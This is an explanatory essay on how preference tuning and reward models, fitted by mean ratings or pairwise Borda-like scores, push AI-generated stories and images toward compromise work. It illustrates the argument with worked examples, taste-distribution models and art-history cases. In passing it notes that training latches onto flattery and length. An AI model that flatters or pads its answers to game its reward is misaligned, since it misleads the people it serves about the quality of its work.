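# Why optimizing for the average rating favors inoffensive stories, poems and images

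## How reader ratings become a training target

Developers use two broad stages to build AI systems that write stories or make images. First they train a base model to predict large amounts of existing text or images. Then they adjust the model until people like its output. Much of this second stage is preference tuning, which is further training on human judgments about which outputs are better. Readers often find the resulting fiction and poetry competent but forgettable. One explanation is that preference tuning aims for a single score that represents readers' average opinion. If tastes are split, a work that nobody minds can score higher than one that half the audience loves and the other half can't stand.

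In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro for a story, in several tones, about an advanced AI that begins its own permanent shutdown. In the surreal version, the machine eats its shutdown sequence, which tastes of rusted iron, and ends on a last byte like a cherry. In the melancholic version, it replays a recording of its dead creator and then follows him into silence. Suppose that half of all readers love the surreal story and half give up after a paragraph, while nearly everyone finds the melancholic one pleasant enough. The surreal story would then be a polarizing work and the melancholic one a compromise work. A rater sees the two side by side and has to pick one.

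Real readers split like this. Sathya and colleagues had 115 people each rate one of twelve stories from 1 to 7. Ratings varied little for stories averaging above 5.5 and much more for those in the middle range, and they conclude that a score around 4.5 often reflects polarization rather than mediocrity. Part of that pattern is arithmetic, since an average close to 7 leaves little room for disagreement, and each story had only 8 to 11 readers. Still, a 4.5 can come from readers who mostly agree or from readers who are sharply divided. After OpenAI showed off a story about grief in March 2025, *Kamila Shamsie and others weigh in on an OpenAI story* (The Express Tribune, 2025) reported that the novelist Jeanette Winterson called it "beautiful and moving", while the column *OpenAI’s short story about grief has critics in floods of tears* (The Irish Times, 2025) described critics as divided between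 tears and outrage.

### Collecting the judgments

Developers can ask people for ratings, where a person scores one output on a scale of, say, 1 to 5, or for rankings, where a person compares outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary data. Training also mostly discards how strongly a person prefers one output to another. In early work on Anthropic's Claude, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, and the researchers then reduced each answer to "chosen" and "rejected". Image companies such as Midjourney show users several pictures for one prompt and tune on whichever the user selects.

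"Average rating" is therefore shorthand when raters choose between pairs, because a high score goes to work that often wins its comparisons. The score is closer to the Borda count (a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others on average) than to a mean on a seven-point scale. Developers ask for preferences because creative work has no correct answer to check against. For example, Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude and one from ChatGPT, and asks which is better.

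For fiction, the judgments come from several sources. In *RLMR* (2025), a project on creative writing, people picked the better of two responses for each of 200,000 training samples. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used existing votes from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where members post stories in answer to a prompt and upvote the ones they like. It paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as preferred, which produced 43,827 training pairs. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 pairs, judged in different ways. Readership counts on the Chinese site Douban decided about 6,000 of them. About 30,000 paired a human story with an AI rewrite containing deliberate flaws, on the assumption that people prefer the original. In another 10,000 or so, the preferred text was an AI continuation that drew on the human author's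 own. A language model chose the winner in the rest.

"Human preference" can mean a paid annotator's choice, a crowd's upvotes, or an AI judge's prediction of either. Reader votes are still in use. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge model trained to predict Reddit votes on stories.

### Fitting the reward model

People can't read every draft that a model produces in training, so developers build a stand-in. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an output into one number. To fit it, developers need a rule that connects numbers to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

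P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two works, exp is the exponential function, which turns any score into a positive number, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. P depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Adding ten points to every work's score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

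The reward model is trained on one pair of works at a time. It scores both works, the formula converts the gap between the scores into a probability for the rater's actual choice, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A confident wrong prediction produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one. If many people compare the same two works, the loss is lowest when each work's predicted probability of being chosen equals the share of people who chose it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as win probabilities aligning with "empirical human win rates". If 60 out of 100 raters choose the melancholic shutdown story, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41 points in its favor.

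### Optimizing the generator

The generator starts out as the reference model, typically a base model after some training in following instructions. It produces outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For any one prompt the objective is:

maximize E[r(y)] − β · KL(q, p)

Here y is an output, p is the reference model's probability distribution over outputs, and q is the distribution of the model in training. E[r(y)] is the expected reward, the average score of outputs drawn from q. Training a generator to raise this average is called mean-reward optimization. KL(q, p), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs drawn from q. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the model in training often produces outputs that were rare under the reference model.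 The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Without the KL penalty, training tends to find outputs that score well but read badly, because the reward model only approximates what people like.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) still starts from this objective, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* gives the same one for image generators.

The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Flip the sign and divide by β, so that the task becomes minimizing the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) − r(y)/β. Fold the reward into the logarithm. What remains is the KL divergence between q and a reweighted version of p, plus a constant that q cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two arguments match, so the best q is the reweighted p itself:

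q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A work's probability after tuning is proportional to its probability before tuning, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, aims for the same solution using the chosen and rejected pairs, without a separate reward model.

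A small β makes the exponential steep, so a modest majority among raters can become near-total dominance in the model's output. Suppose the reference model was equally likely to write either shutdown story, and the melancholic one leads by 0.41 points. With β at 1, the tuned model writes the two stories in a ratio of 60 to 40, the same split as among the raters. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 58 to 1, and the surreal story appears less than 2% of the time. Real training only approximates these figures, which come from the formula.

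### Where the readers disappear

A standard training record holds a prompt, a chosen work and a rejected work, but doesn't identify who chose. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 60 firmly prefer a melancholic story and 40 firmly prefer a surreal one. In a second group of 100, everyone is close to indifferent and would pick the melancholic story six times out of ten. The melancholic story wins 60% of comparisons in both groups, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives both the same score gap of 0.41 and the generator receives the same training. But favoring the melancholic story deprives 40 people in the first group of the story they firmly prefer, while it makes little difference to anyone in the second.

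Some readers' preferences are lost before the reward model is trained. An upvote total doesn't record which forum members liked which stories. Fein and colleagues then dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. This was a sensible way to remove noise, but the reward model never trains on pairs that split the forum almost evenly. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) used AI judges instead, having several language models vote on each pair of stories and keeping only the pairs with high agreement.

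Paid annotators disagree too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labelers who produced the training data for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the template for these three steps, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The paper describes this as quite high for such a complex task, and it probably is. But two labelers would still choose differently in more than a quarter of comparisons, even though they had passed a screening test and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

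If raters disagree mostly because of carelessness or mood, pooling their ratings is right because the errors cancel. If they disagree because of stable differences in taste, pooling erases those differences. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) take the second view in *The Reader is the Metric*. They modeled the preferences of 101 readers across five datasets and found two clusters. One, mostly lay readers, valued readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, valued thematic development, rhetorical variety and shifts of feeling. A single score fitted to both clusters describes neither, and it falls closer to whichever group did more of the labeling. Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open question in the field.

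### Bland, alike, or inoffensive

People who dislike AI writing tend to treat three different complaints as one. A story may be bland, meaning that it lacks strong tone, conflict or stylistic risk. A set of stories may be homogeneous, meaning that they are too similar to each other. Or a model may avoid anything that could offend someone. Each of these can occur without the others. A thousand copies of one savage satire are homogeneous, but they are neither bland nor inoffensive. Mild stories can be bland even if each is about a different subject. The surreal shutdown story contains nothing offensive in the ordinary sense, but it could easily divide readers.

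Blandness, homogeneity and inoffensiveness each require different evidence. To show blandness, a researcher can examine works one at a time, preferably comparing each with what the reference model or a human writer produced from the same prompt. Showing homogeneity takes many outputs, and the researcher has to specify whether they are repeated samples from one model, samples from different models, or what different users received. For inoffensiveness, the relevant evidence is either the subject matter or the lowest ratings, which show whether anyone hates the work. An average hides those low ratings.

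In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) finds that the research vocabulary for variation in outputs is badly fragmented. Dhingra points out that sameness is a fault in creative writing but a virtue in safety, where a model should hold to its limits however a user phrases the request. Dhingra also cites work claiming that averaging over diverse preferences yields models that fail to differentiate between users. That claim is about homogeneity and doesn't establish that the outputs are inoffensive, since every user could get the same shocking story.

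Popular stories are also not always inoffensive. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs closely and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humor, in one case close to obscene, while many losing stories felt dry. Fifty pairs from a forum of fiction enthusiasts are weak evidence about readers in general, but they count against the idea that a popular vote must favor inoffensive work.

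One explanation for these faults is that raters' tastes are split, so a pooled score favors compromise work. A rival explanation is that raters share a liking for the familiar, whether or not their tastes are otherwise split. This includes typicality bias, a preference for usual wording over unusual wording of equal quality. Others point to the training process, because a steep enough exponential weighting of scores concentrates outputs on a few favorites even when every rater agrees. Some defend the average, arguing that a story most people like is a reasonable choice for a developer who has to serve one story to a stranger.

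## The averaging explanation: when a compromise gets the best mean rating

Krea, a company that makes image-generation tools, stated the averaging explanation bluntly in 2025. It had worked with Black Forest Labs, the developer of the FLUX image models, on a model meant to avoid the "AI look" of waxy skin, bright light and heavily blurred backgrounds. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* introduced the model as "opinionated", which makes sense as a selling point if you share Krea's view of what had gone wrong with other models.

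Krea separates goals that have a right answer from matters of taste. A hand should have five fingers and a street sign should carry the words the user asked for, so more judgments from more varied people help a model get them right. But Krea calls mixing people's tastes "almost adversarial". Suppose one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings. A developer could easily tune a model for either of them, but if the developer merges their judgments, the pooled preferences lean too weakly toward either style to satisfy either user. In *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), Krea expects such a merger to produce simple symmetric compositions, softened textures and collapsed color grading. Krea therefore tuned its own model toward one deliberate artistic direction.

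Averaging is only part of Krea's explanation. Krea also found that LAION Aesthetics, a scoring model that developers often use to select training images, is biased toward pictures of women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright scenes. A model trained on images selected that way could pick up the AI look even if its raters agreed about everything. Lee, Millon and colleagues shift the emphasis in the later *Krea 2 Technical Report*, writing that many systems converged on "a narrow set of default aesthetics" while the field was optimizing for reliability.

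For prose, Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook on preference tuning cited earlier, gives five causes in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in his newsletter:

1. Style isn't a leading objective. Preference training balances helpfulness, clarity, honesty and more, and style is harder to measure than most of them.
2. Aggregate preferences suppress quirks. Companies optimize for "the average user", although users probably disagree about what good writing is.
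3. Good writing has friction. It takes longer to read, most ChatGPT users want to get the information quickly, and annotators are often paid per item, so they have a reason to move on.
4. Training latches on to easier signals, such as flattery and length.
5. Companies train models to be neutral on sensitive topics and to avoid strong opinions, while the best writing has a clear opinion.

Only the point about the average user depends on averaging different tastes. The other problems could arise even if every reader had the same taste. For example, annotators in a hurry might all mark down the same dense paragraph.

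Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an image model aligned with general taste serves "an imaginary, abstract person modeled by the mean preference" of the species, rather than any actual user. They borrow the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term "value capture", which describes how people come to express a rich value as a simple number, like a step count or a grade average, and then let that number dictate their decisions. They argue that a single reward score for beauty is a classic case. They accept that a mean preference exists as a statistic, that a model following it is working as designed, and that general taste may be a reasonable default. Their main complaint, which their experiments test, is that models override users who explicitly ask for something ugly or unsettling. That could happen without any split in taste, if nearly all raters preferred pretty pictures.

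The imaginary average person can also be defined in two ways. One is to average people's tastes and treat the style halfway between them as the ideal. The other is to average people's ratings of each work. Mean-reward optimization averages ratings, so its target is the work with the highest mean rating, which may or may not be close to the halfway style.

### Three stories and two groups of readers

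Let story A be the surreal story about the AI's shutdown, story B a black comedy on the same subject, and story C the melancholic one. Suppose two groups of readers of equal size rate the stories from 1 to 10, and a developer trains directly on the ratings.

| Story | Group 1 | Group 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (surreal) | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B (black comedy) | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| C (melancholic) | 7 | 7 | 7 |

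Story C wins, although it is nobody's favorite. Every reader would have been happier with either A or B, but they disagree about which.

The general rule is simple. With two equal groups, a polarizing work's mean is the midpoint between the fans' rating L and the detractors' rating D. A compromise that everyone rates c wins only if

c > (L + D)/2

If A and B instead get 10 from their fans and 5 from everyone else, each averages 7.5 and beats C's 7. The fans' ratings have risen by one point and the detractors' by two, so most of the change comes from people who still don't like the story but no longer mind it much. Whether a compromise wins therefore depends on the detractors at least as much as on the fans.

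The rule also limits how disappointing a winning compromise can be. If everyone gave C a 5, A and B would beat it with their original mean of 6. So Krea's claim that pooled taste satisfies neither side should be taken to mean only that people get a 7 when they could have had a 9. If a model trained on pooled ratings makes images that both groups actively dislike, even though it could have made either group's favorite, averaging can't be the whole reason. The reward model may predict the ratings badly, or the training may not have found the high-scoring images.

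C's advantage as a compromise shrinks when one group of readers is larger than the other. If a share w of readers loves A and rates it 9, and the rest rate it 3, its mean is 9w + 3(1 − w), or 3 + 6w. With w at 60%, A's mean is 6.6, still below C's 7. A overtakes C once more than two-thirds of readers love it.

So far the ratings have measured liking accurately, but a scale from 1 to 10 can't record opinions beyond its endpoints. Suppose A's fans like it so much that their true score would be 14, while its detractors stay at 3. A's true mean is 8.5, well above C's, but the fans can only give it a 10, so its recorded mean is 6.5 and C wins. If half the readers give a story 4 or less, the other half can't lift its mean above C's on this scale, however much they love it. The scale can also hide intense dislike. Suppose C had a mean of 5 and another story had true scores of 10 and −2. With a true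 mean of 4, that story should lose. But its detractors can't rate it below 1, so its recorded mean is 5.5 and it wins.

Anyone who averages ratings assumes that one reader's points are worth the same as another's. Nobody can check this, so one may fairly worry that a score of 14 means nothing, but the same worry applies to the 7s and 9s.

### Readers on a line of styles

In the three-story example, we assumed that C gets a 7 from everybody. To see when a compromise would score that well, we can place styles on a line, from very plain prose on the left to very ornate prose on the right. Half of the readers have their ideal at −d and the other half at +d. A work can be at any point x, and each reader likes it less the farther it is from their ideal. Whether a compromise at 0 gets the best mean rating depends on how liking falls with distance.

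Suppose that a reader's loss is the square of the distance. The average loss for a work at x is

½(x + d)² + ½(x − d)² = x² + d²

The average loss is smallest at x = 0, so the center gets the best mean rating however far apart the two groups are. At the center, the loss is d² for every reader. At either group's favorite, it is zero for half of the readers and 4d² for the other half, which averages to 2d².

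If the loss is instead the plain distance, moving a work between the two ideals brings it closer to one group's ideal by as much as it takes it away from the other's. The average loss is therefore d at every point between the ideals, and the center ties with both groups' favorites. A developer optimizing for the average rating has no reason to choose or avoid blandness.

In both cases a reader's loss grows without limit as distance increases, but real readers give up at some point. It is more plausible that appeal follows a bell curve, exp(−distance²/2s²), which is 1 at the reader's ideal and falls toward zero. The width s measures how tolerant the reader is. Appeal is about 0.61 at a distance of s, 0.14 at 2s and 0.01 at 3s.

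The average appeal of a work at x now works out to

exp(−(x² + d²)/2s²) · cosh(xd/s²)

where cosh(z) is the average of exp(z) and exp(−z). Dividing by the value at the center, exp(−d²/2s²), gives the ratio by which a work at x does better or worse than the center:

exp(−x²/2s²) · cosh(xd/s²)

For any z other than zero, cosh(z) is less than exp(z²/2), so the ratio is less than exp(−(x²/2s²)(1 − d²/s²)). If d is at most s, this bound never exceeds 1, and the center has a higher average rating than every other work. If d is greater than s, the center no longer has the highest average. Close to zero, cosh(z) is approximately 1 + z²/2, so the ratio is approximately 1 + (x²/2s²)(d²/s² − 1), and a small step in either direction raises the average.

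The reason is the shape of the bell curve, which gets steeper up to a distance of s from its peak and flattens beyond that. If the center is within s of both groups' peaks, a step toward one group lowers the other group's ratings more than it raises the first group's. If the center is farther than s from both peaks, the step raises the first group's ratings more than it lowers the other's, because the readers left behind had already mostly lost interest.

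With s = 1 and d = 0.8, the center has an average appeal of 0.73 and either group's favorite has 0.64. With d = 2, the center drops to 0.14 and each favorite gets 0.50, nearly all from its own fans. The switch is somewhat gradual. At d = 1.2, the best works sit at about −1.0 and +1.0, each slightly closer to the center than the nearest group's favorite.

If the groups are unequal, with 60% of readers on the left and 40% on the right, every answer moves to the left:

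| How liking falls with distance | Best work, 50/50 split | Best work, 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | Center, for any d | A fifth of the way from the center to the majority's favorite |
| Plain distance | Every point between the ideals ties | Majority's favorite |
| Bell curve, s = 1, d = 0.8 | Center | Almost halfway from the center to the majority's favorite |
| Bell curve, s = 1, d = 2 | Either group's favorite, very nearly | Majority's favorite, very nearly |

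In the last row, the majority's favorite has an average appeal of 0.60, compared with 0.40 for the minority's favorite and 0.14 for the center. Optimizing the average in this case produces the majority's favorite rather than a compromise. If 60% of readers wanted ornate prose, the model would write it. The result would hardly be bland, though it would arguably be unfair to the other 40%, who would get almost nothing from it.

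Guo and colleagues' imaginary average person is thus a literal description only when loss is squared distance, because only then is the work with the best average rating always at the mean of the readers' ideals. If loss is plain distance, that work is at the median, and if each reader's ratings follow a narrow bell curve, it is near the most common ideal.

Economists have studied the same issue in elections, where candidates choose policies much as a developer chooses a style. In *Voter Preferences, Polarization, and Electoral Policies*, Kamada and Kojima (2014) study two candidates facing a polarized electorate. The candidates' policies move apart if and only if voters' utility is convex enough, meaning roughly that voters who are already far from a policy hardly care if it moves farther away. Most earlier models assumed concave, or dome-shaped, utility. Kamada and Kojima think concave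 utility may suit economic policy, but convex utility may better suit moral or religious questions.

It's unclear whether taste in fiction is more like taxation or religion. A reader who abandons the surreal story after a paragraph presumably doesn't care how much stranger it gets. Ratings also flatten out at the bottom of the scale, because nobody can rate a story below 1, so the squared loss can't describe the recorded ratings of readers who are very far apart. This is awkward for the averaging explanation, because its standard example is the work that people either love or hate, and a compromise is least likely to win when the two camps are that far apart. The explanation works better for milder differences, among readers who could get some pleasure from each other's favorites. The scores of 9, 7 and 3 fit that description if C is halfway between A and B, because going halfway lowers a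 reader's rating by two points and going the rest of the way lowers it by four more.

Stories differ in more than their position on a line. A story could please both groups by being funnier or better plotted than its rivals, without being halfway between the styles the groups prefer. It would also get the best average rating, and neither group would have reason to complain.

### Simple images, complex songs

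Psychologists have data on something close to the line of styles, which is how much people like images of different complexity. Since Daniel Berlyne's work, many studies have reported that average liking follows an upside-down U, highest for moderately complex images. In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) suspected that this average was misleading. They had 30 people rate 144 gray geometric patterns from 1 to 9, first for liking and then for complexity. The pooled ratings produced the same upside-down U.

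They then grouped participants with similar ratings using a clustering algorithm. Twenty people liked the patterns less as complexity rose (a correlation of −0.79 between liking and complexity), and ten liked them more (0.87). Judging by these trends, the patterns of medium complexity that did best on average were neither group's favorites. A developer who trained an image generator on the pooled ratings would steer it toward those patterns.

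To produce that peak in the center, each group's liking must have followed a dome-shaped curve, dropping faster toward the end that the group disliked. Opposite slopes alone wouldn't be enough, because the average of two straight lines is another straight line.

The study by Güçlütürk and colleagues was small, and its participants were mostly young adults who looked at abstract patterns for one second each. The algorithm returns as many groups as the researchers ask for. Two groups fit better than any number from three to eight, but their test couldn't compare two groups with a single group. The researchers also rescaled each person's ratings to a common spread. That is sensible if people use the scale differently, but it also removes any real difference in how strongly they feel.

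The same approach gave a different result for music. Güçlütürk and van Lier (2019), in *Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music*, analyzed ratings from 353 people who had each heard 25 short song excerpts, from bluegrass to avant-garde classical. Again, people fell into two groups, 190 who preferred more complex songs and 163 who preferred simpler ones. But the pooled curve was nearly flat, with no significant slope or bend, so moderately complex songs gained no clear advantage from the disagreement. This looks much like the tie under plain distance.

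Güçlütürk and van Lier also mention a study of fractal-like images that found four groups, one of which preferred the middle of the range. So a work that looks like a compromise may be somebody's favorite, which is a reason to check individual ratings before deciding.

### The Most Wanted painting

In 1993, long before image models, the Soviet émigré artists Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid hired researchers to telephone 1,001 Americans and ask them 102 questions about what they liked in a painting. The Irish Times' *All in the best possible taste* reports that 88% wanted a landscape, 44% named blue as their favorite color and 67% wanted something the size of a dishwasher. The artists combined these preferences in *America's Most Wanted*, which shows George Washington by a blue lake with some deer and three fully clothed people at leisure. They later polled people in more than a dozen other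 countries.

The philosopher and critic Arthur Danto couldn't imagine anyone enjoying the American painting, least of all the people whose taste it was supposed to reflect. People who want wild animals and people who want George Washington don't want a picture of both. "Conjunction can be displeasing even if the conjuncts are pleasing," he wrote. ARTMargins' *This is Not a Book* gives the essay's title as "Can it be the Most Wanted Painting even if nobody Wants it?"

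*America's Most Wanted* is an imperfect precedent for the averaging explanation because the artists pooled people's answers differently from the way preference tuning does. Melamid says in *Outtakes* that they took "the various elements people favoured" and made paintings with them. Respondents never scored a finished picture, whereas a reward model normally scores the whole image. If Danto is right, the painting would get a very low average rating, and training would steer a generator away from it.

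VisionReward, a reward model that Guo and colleagues describe, is a closer AI counterpart. It rates an image separately on features such as lighting, color and detail, then combines the ratings into one score by linear regression. Adding up separate ratings can miss a clash between parts that are pleasing on their own, unless one of the ratings covers it. So Danto's objection applies to some reward models, but it is an objection to scoring works in pieces, and would hold even if all viewers had the same taste.

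The poll also found much less disagreement than the artists had expected. Melamid told The Nation (1994) that they had planned different pictures for people of different incomes, but dropped the idea because every group wanted the same blue landscape with soft curves and clothed figures. Blue became less popular as income and education rose, but remained the favorite at every level. Results from other countries were similar, although the Dutch wanted an abstract painting. This evidence suggests that the blue lake reflects a widely shared taste more than a compromise between opposing ones.

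Perhaps people disagreed more than the poll's questions could show. Respondents most often chose portraits of themselves, their children and the like when asked what they would commission if money were no object. At a public forum, a vet named Bob asked for Yankee Stadium at night with Mickey Mantle at bat, and a first-grader wanted herself and her friend Diana playing in a field with flowers. A choice between indoor and outdoor scenes won't reveal either wish. Gill argues in *Artist Web Projects Spotlight* that the poll reshaped real desires to fit a reduced set of terms, and Melamid blamed the poll rather than the people for the dull results.

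Some people may have wanted the paintings. Ross (1995), in *Poll Stars*, calls the art "wretched" but also reports that most pictures at the Moscow street stalls where people bought art were still landscapes of this sort. When Russian television asked public figures about their country's version, an army commander approved and a nationalist leader didn't. Danto was guessing about other people's taste, and he may well have been right, but ratings of the finished canvas would have been more useful.

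### Why the generator doesn't take turns

If half of the readers love A and the other half love B, it might seem that a model should write A half of the time and B the other half. Mean-reward optimization gives it no credit for doing so. Let q(A), q(B) and q(C) be the probabilities that the model writes each story. The expected reward is

q(A) · 6 + q(B) · 6 + q(C) · 7

The expected rating is an average of the three scores, weighted by the probabilities, so it can't exceed the highest score. An even mix of A and B scores 6. Writing C every time scores 7, and any mix that includes A or B scores less than that. For any number of works and any scores, some single work does at least as well as the best mixture.

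Even if A and B are the best works available, a model that writes only A gets the same expected reward as one that alternates between them, because with the ratings of 10 and 5 both works average 7.5. The second group of readers would notice the difference. According to ARTMargins, Komar once raised a similar puzzle with a statistics professor. He asked whether, if he ate a chicken and Melamid ate none, the statistics would show that each had eaten half. The professor explained that his method dealt with chicken consumption in general.

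In practice, the KL penalty preserves some variety. If the reference model is equally likely to write A, B or C, the optimal tuned model with β at 1 writes C about 58% of the time and A and B about 21% each. With β at 0.25, C's share is over 96%. The remaining variety comes from the reference model and the penalty, because mixing outputs never raises the expected reward above that of the best one.

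This assumes that each reader receives one story. Suppose instead that each reader sees two and keeps the better one. If the model offers A and B, everyone ends up with a 9. A and C give 9 to one group and 7 to the other, for an average of 8. Mean-reward optimization would supply two copies of C, which give everyone a 7, a lower average than any pair of different stories.

The model doesn't even have to coordinate the pair. Let it choose between A and B by tossing a coin for each story. After k stories, a reader has failed to get the favorite with probability (1/2)^k, so the expected rating of the best story seen is

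9 − 6 · (1/2)^k

One story gives 6, which is worse than C's 7, but two give 7.5 and three give 8.25. Adding more copies of C still gives 7.

People who use image generators such as Midjourney are often in this position, since they choose from several pictures. If training scores each picture on its own, the objective doesn't reward variety among the pictures a user sees. A developer could instead score the whole set by its best member for each user. The objective would then contain products such as q(A) · q(B), so a mixture could win. How much users would gain depends on how much effort it takes to compare the options. Four images take a few seconds to compare, while a reader who has to finish two novels to keep the better one may prefer a single book that is a safe 7.

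## What changes when readers compare two works instead of scoring them

A reward model can learn to predict readers' ratings, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error for any work is its mean rating. The earlier examples of compromise assumed this kind of training. But most reward models learn from choices between two works, and a choice doesn't record how much more the reader liked the winner.

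Developers have a good reason to ask for comparisons anyway. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected expert judgments of aesthetic quality as both scores and comparisons. On a scale from 1 to 5, one rater's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. Raters gave a 1 or a 5 anywhere from 10% to 81% of the time. When they compared works instead, their rankings agreed more closely with the group's. A harsh rater and a generous one can choose the same winner, so comparisons remove differences in how people use a scale, but they also remove real differences in how much people care.

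In the three-story example, the compromise had the best mean rating. If readers instead compare two stories at a time and always choose the one they would rate higher, every pair splits them 50/50, and the reward model gives all three stories the same score.

### The reward ranks works by Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a reward model learns when its raters disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater was. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to comparisons with hidden context orders the works by Borda count.

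Here, a work's Borda count is the probability that a random reader prefers it to a random work from the pool that readers are comparing. A comparison of a work with itself counts as half a win. The proof is short, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace its key equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Write s(t) for the Bradley-Terry probability that a work wins when its score is t points higher than its opponent's. Training raises a work's score if the work wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers it if the work wins less often. At the best fit, the predicted and actual win rates of each work y must therefore match on average:

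average over works z in the pool of s(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y)

The left side depends on y only through its score r(y), and it increases with r(y). So a work with a higher Borda count than another must also have a higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each work any score. In practice, a reward model calculates scores from features that many works share, so adjusting one score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model with this restriction can rank one work above another even when every reader prefers the second. The Borda count is therefore better seen as the target of training than as its guaranteed result.

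Direct preference optimization has the same problem, even though it skips the reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the higher a work's Borda count, the more this method raises the work's probability relative to the reference model.

### Percentiles instead of ratings

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give an identity that makes the Borda count easier to compare with the mean rating:

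Borda(y) = average over readers of F(u(y))

Here u(y) is how much a reader likes the work, and F turns that into a percentile, which is the share of the pool the reader likes less plus half the share the reader likes equally. The identity holds because it doesn't matter whether we average over readers or over works first. So we can calculate a Borda count by finding where each reader would rank the work in the whole pool and averaging those positions, whereas mean-rating training averages the ratings themselves.

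Suppose a reader's ratings of the pool follow a bell curve. A work two standard deviations above the reader's average is at about the 98th percentile. A work four standard deviations above is twice as far from average, but its percentile is only about two points higher. The same thing happens at the bottom of the ranking, so percentiles understate both extreme love and extreme dislike.

This can lead a model to neglect a minority with a lot at stake, but Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat it as always bad, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

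In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) reach a similar conclusion without percentiles. They assume that readers choose with some randomness and that the differences between the works follow a normal distribution. The fitted reward is then a weighted average of readers' tastes, with more weight on readers whose choices are less predictable, such as those who are torn between the two works in most pairs.

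### A divisive item loses almost half its score

To test the theorem, Siththaranjan and colleagues invented a pool of items numbered from 0 to 1, with every number equally common. If an item's number, a, is below 0.8, everyone values it at a. If a is 0.8 or higher, half the people value the item at 2a and the other half at 0. The mean utility of every item is therefore a, so a developer who maximized the mean would choose the item numbered 1.

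Fans are the people who value the top items at 2a, and detractors are everyone else. Fans rank all the items in numerical order, so an item's percentile among them is a. Detractors put the top fifth of the pool at the bottom. They rank a consensus item, one below 0.8, above every item with a lower number and above the whole top fifth, which gives it a percentile of a + 0.2. A divisive item, one from 0.8 up, beats nothing and ties with a fifth of the pool. Each tie counts as half a win, so its percentile is 0.1. Averaging the two groups gives a Borda count of a + 0.1 below 0.8, and (a + 0.1)/2 from 0.8 up.

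| Item | Mean utility | Percentile for fans | Percentile for detractors | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (consensus) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (consensus) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 (divisive) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 (divisive) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The divisive item at 0.9 has the same Borda count as the consensus item at 0.4, although its mean utility is more than twice as high. The item at 1.0 has the highest mean utility in the pool but ranks below every consensus item between 0.45 and 0.8. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on simulated comparisons, its scores closely followed the Borda count.

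Percentiles don't capture how strongly readers prefer one work to another, as the items at 0.9 and 0.7 show. Choosing the divisive one raises fans' utility by 1.1 and lowers detractors' by 0.7, but it raises fans' percentile by 20 points and lowers detractors' by 80. This is because few items lie between the two in the fans' ranking, while most of the pool does in the detractors' ranking.

In this case, averaging ratings would have favored the divisive item, while comparisons favor the compromise. This somewhat strengthens the averaging explanation where it was weakest, because a compromise tends to lose on mean ratings when readers' tastes are far apart, but a reward trained on comparisons can still rank it higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues chose the numbers to separate the two rankings, so their example doesn't show how often this happens with stories.

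### When the divisive story wins

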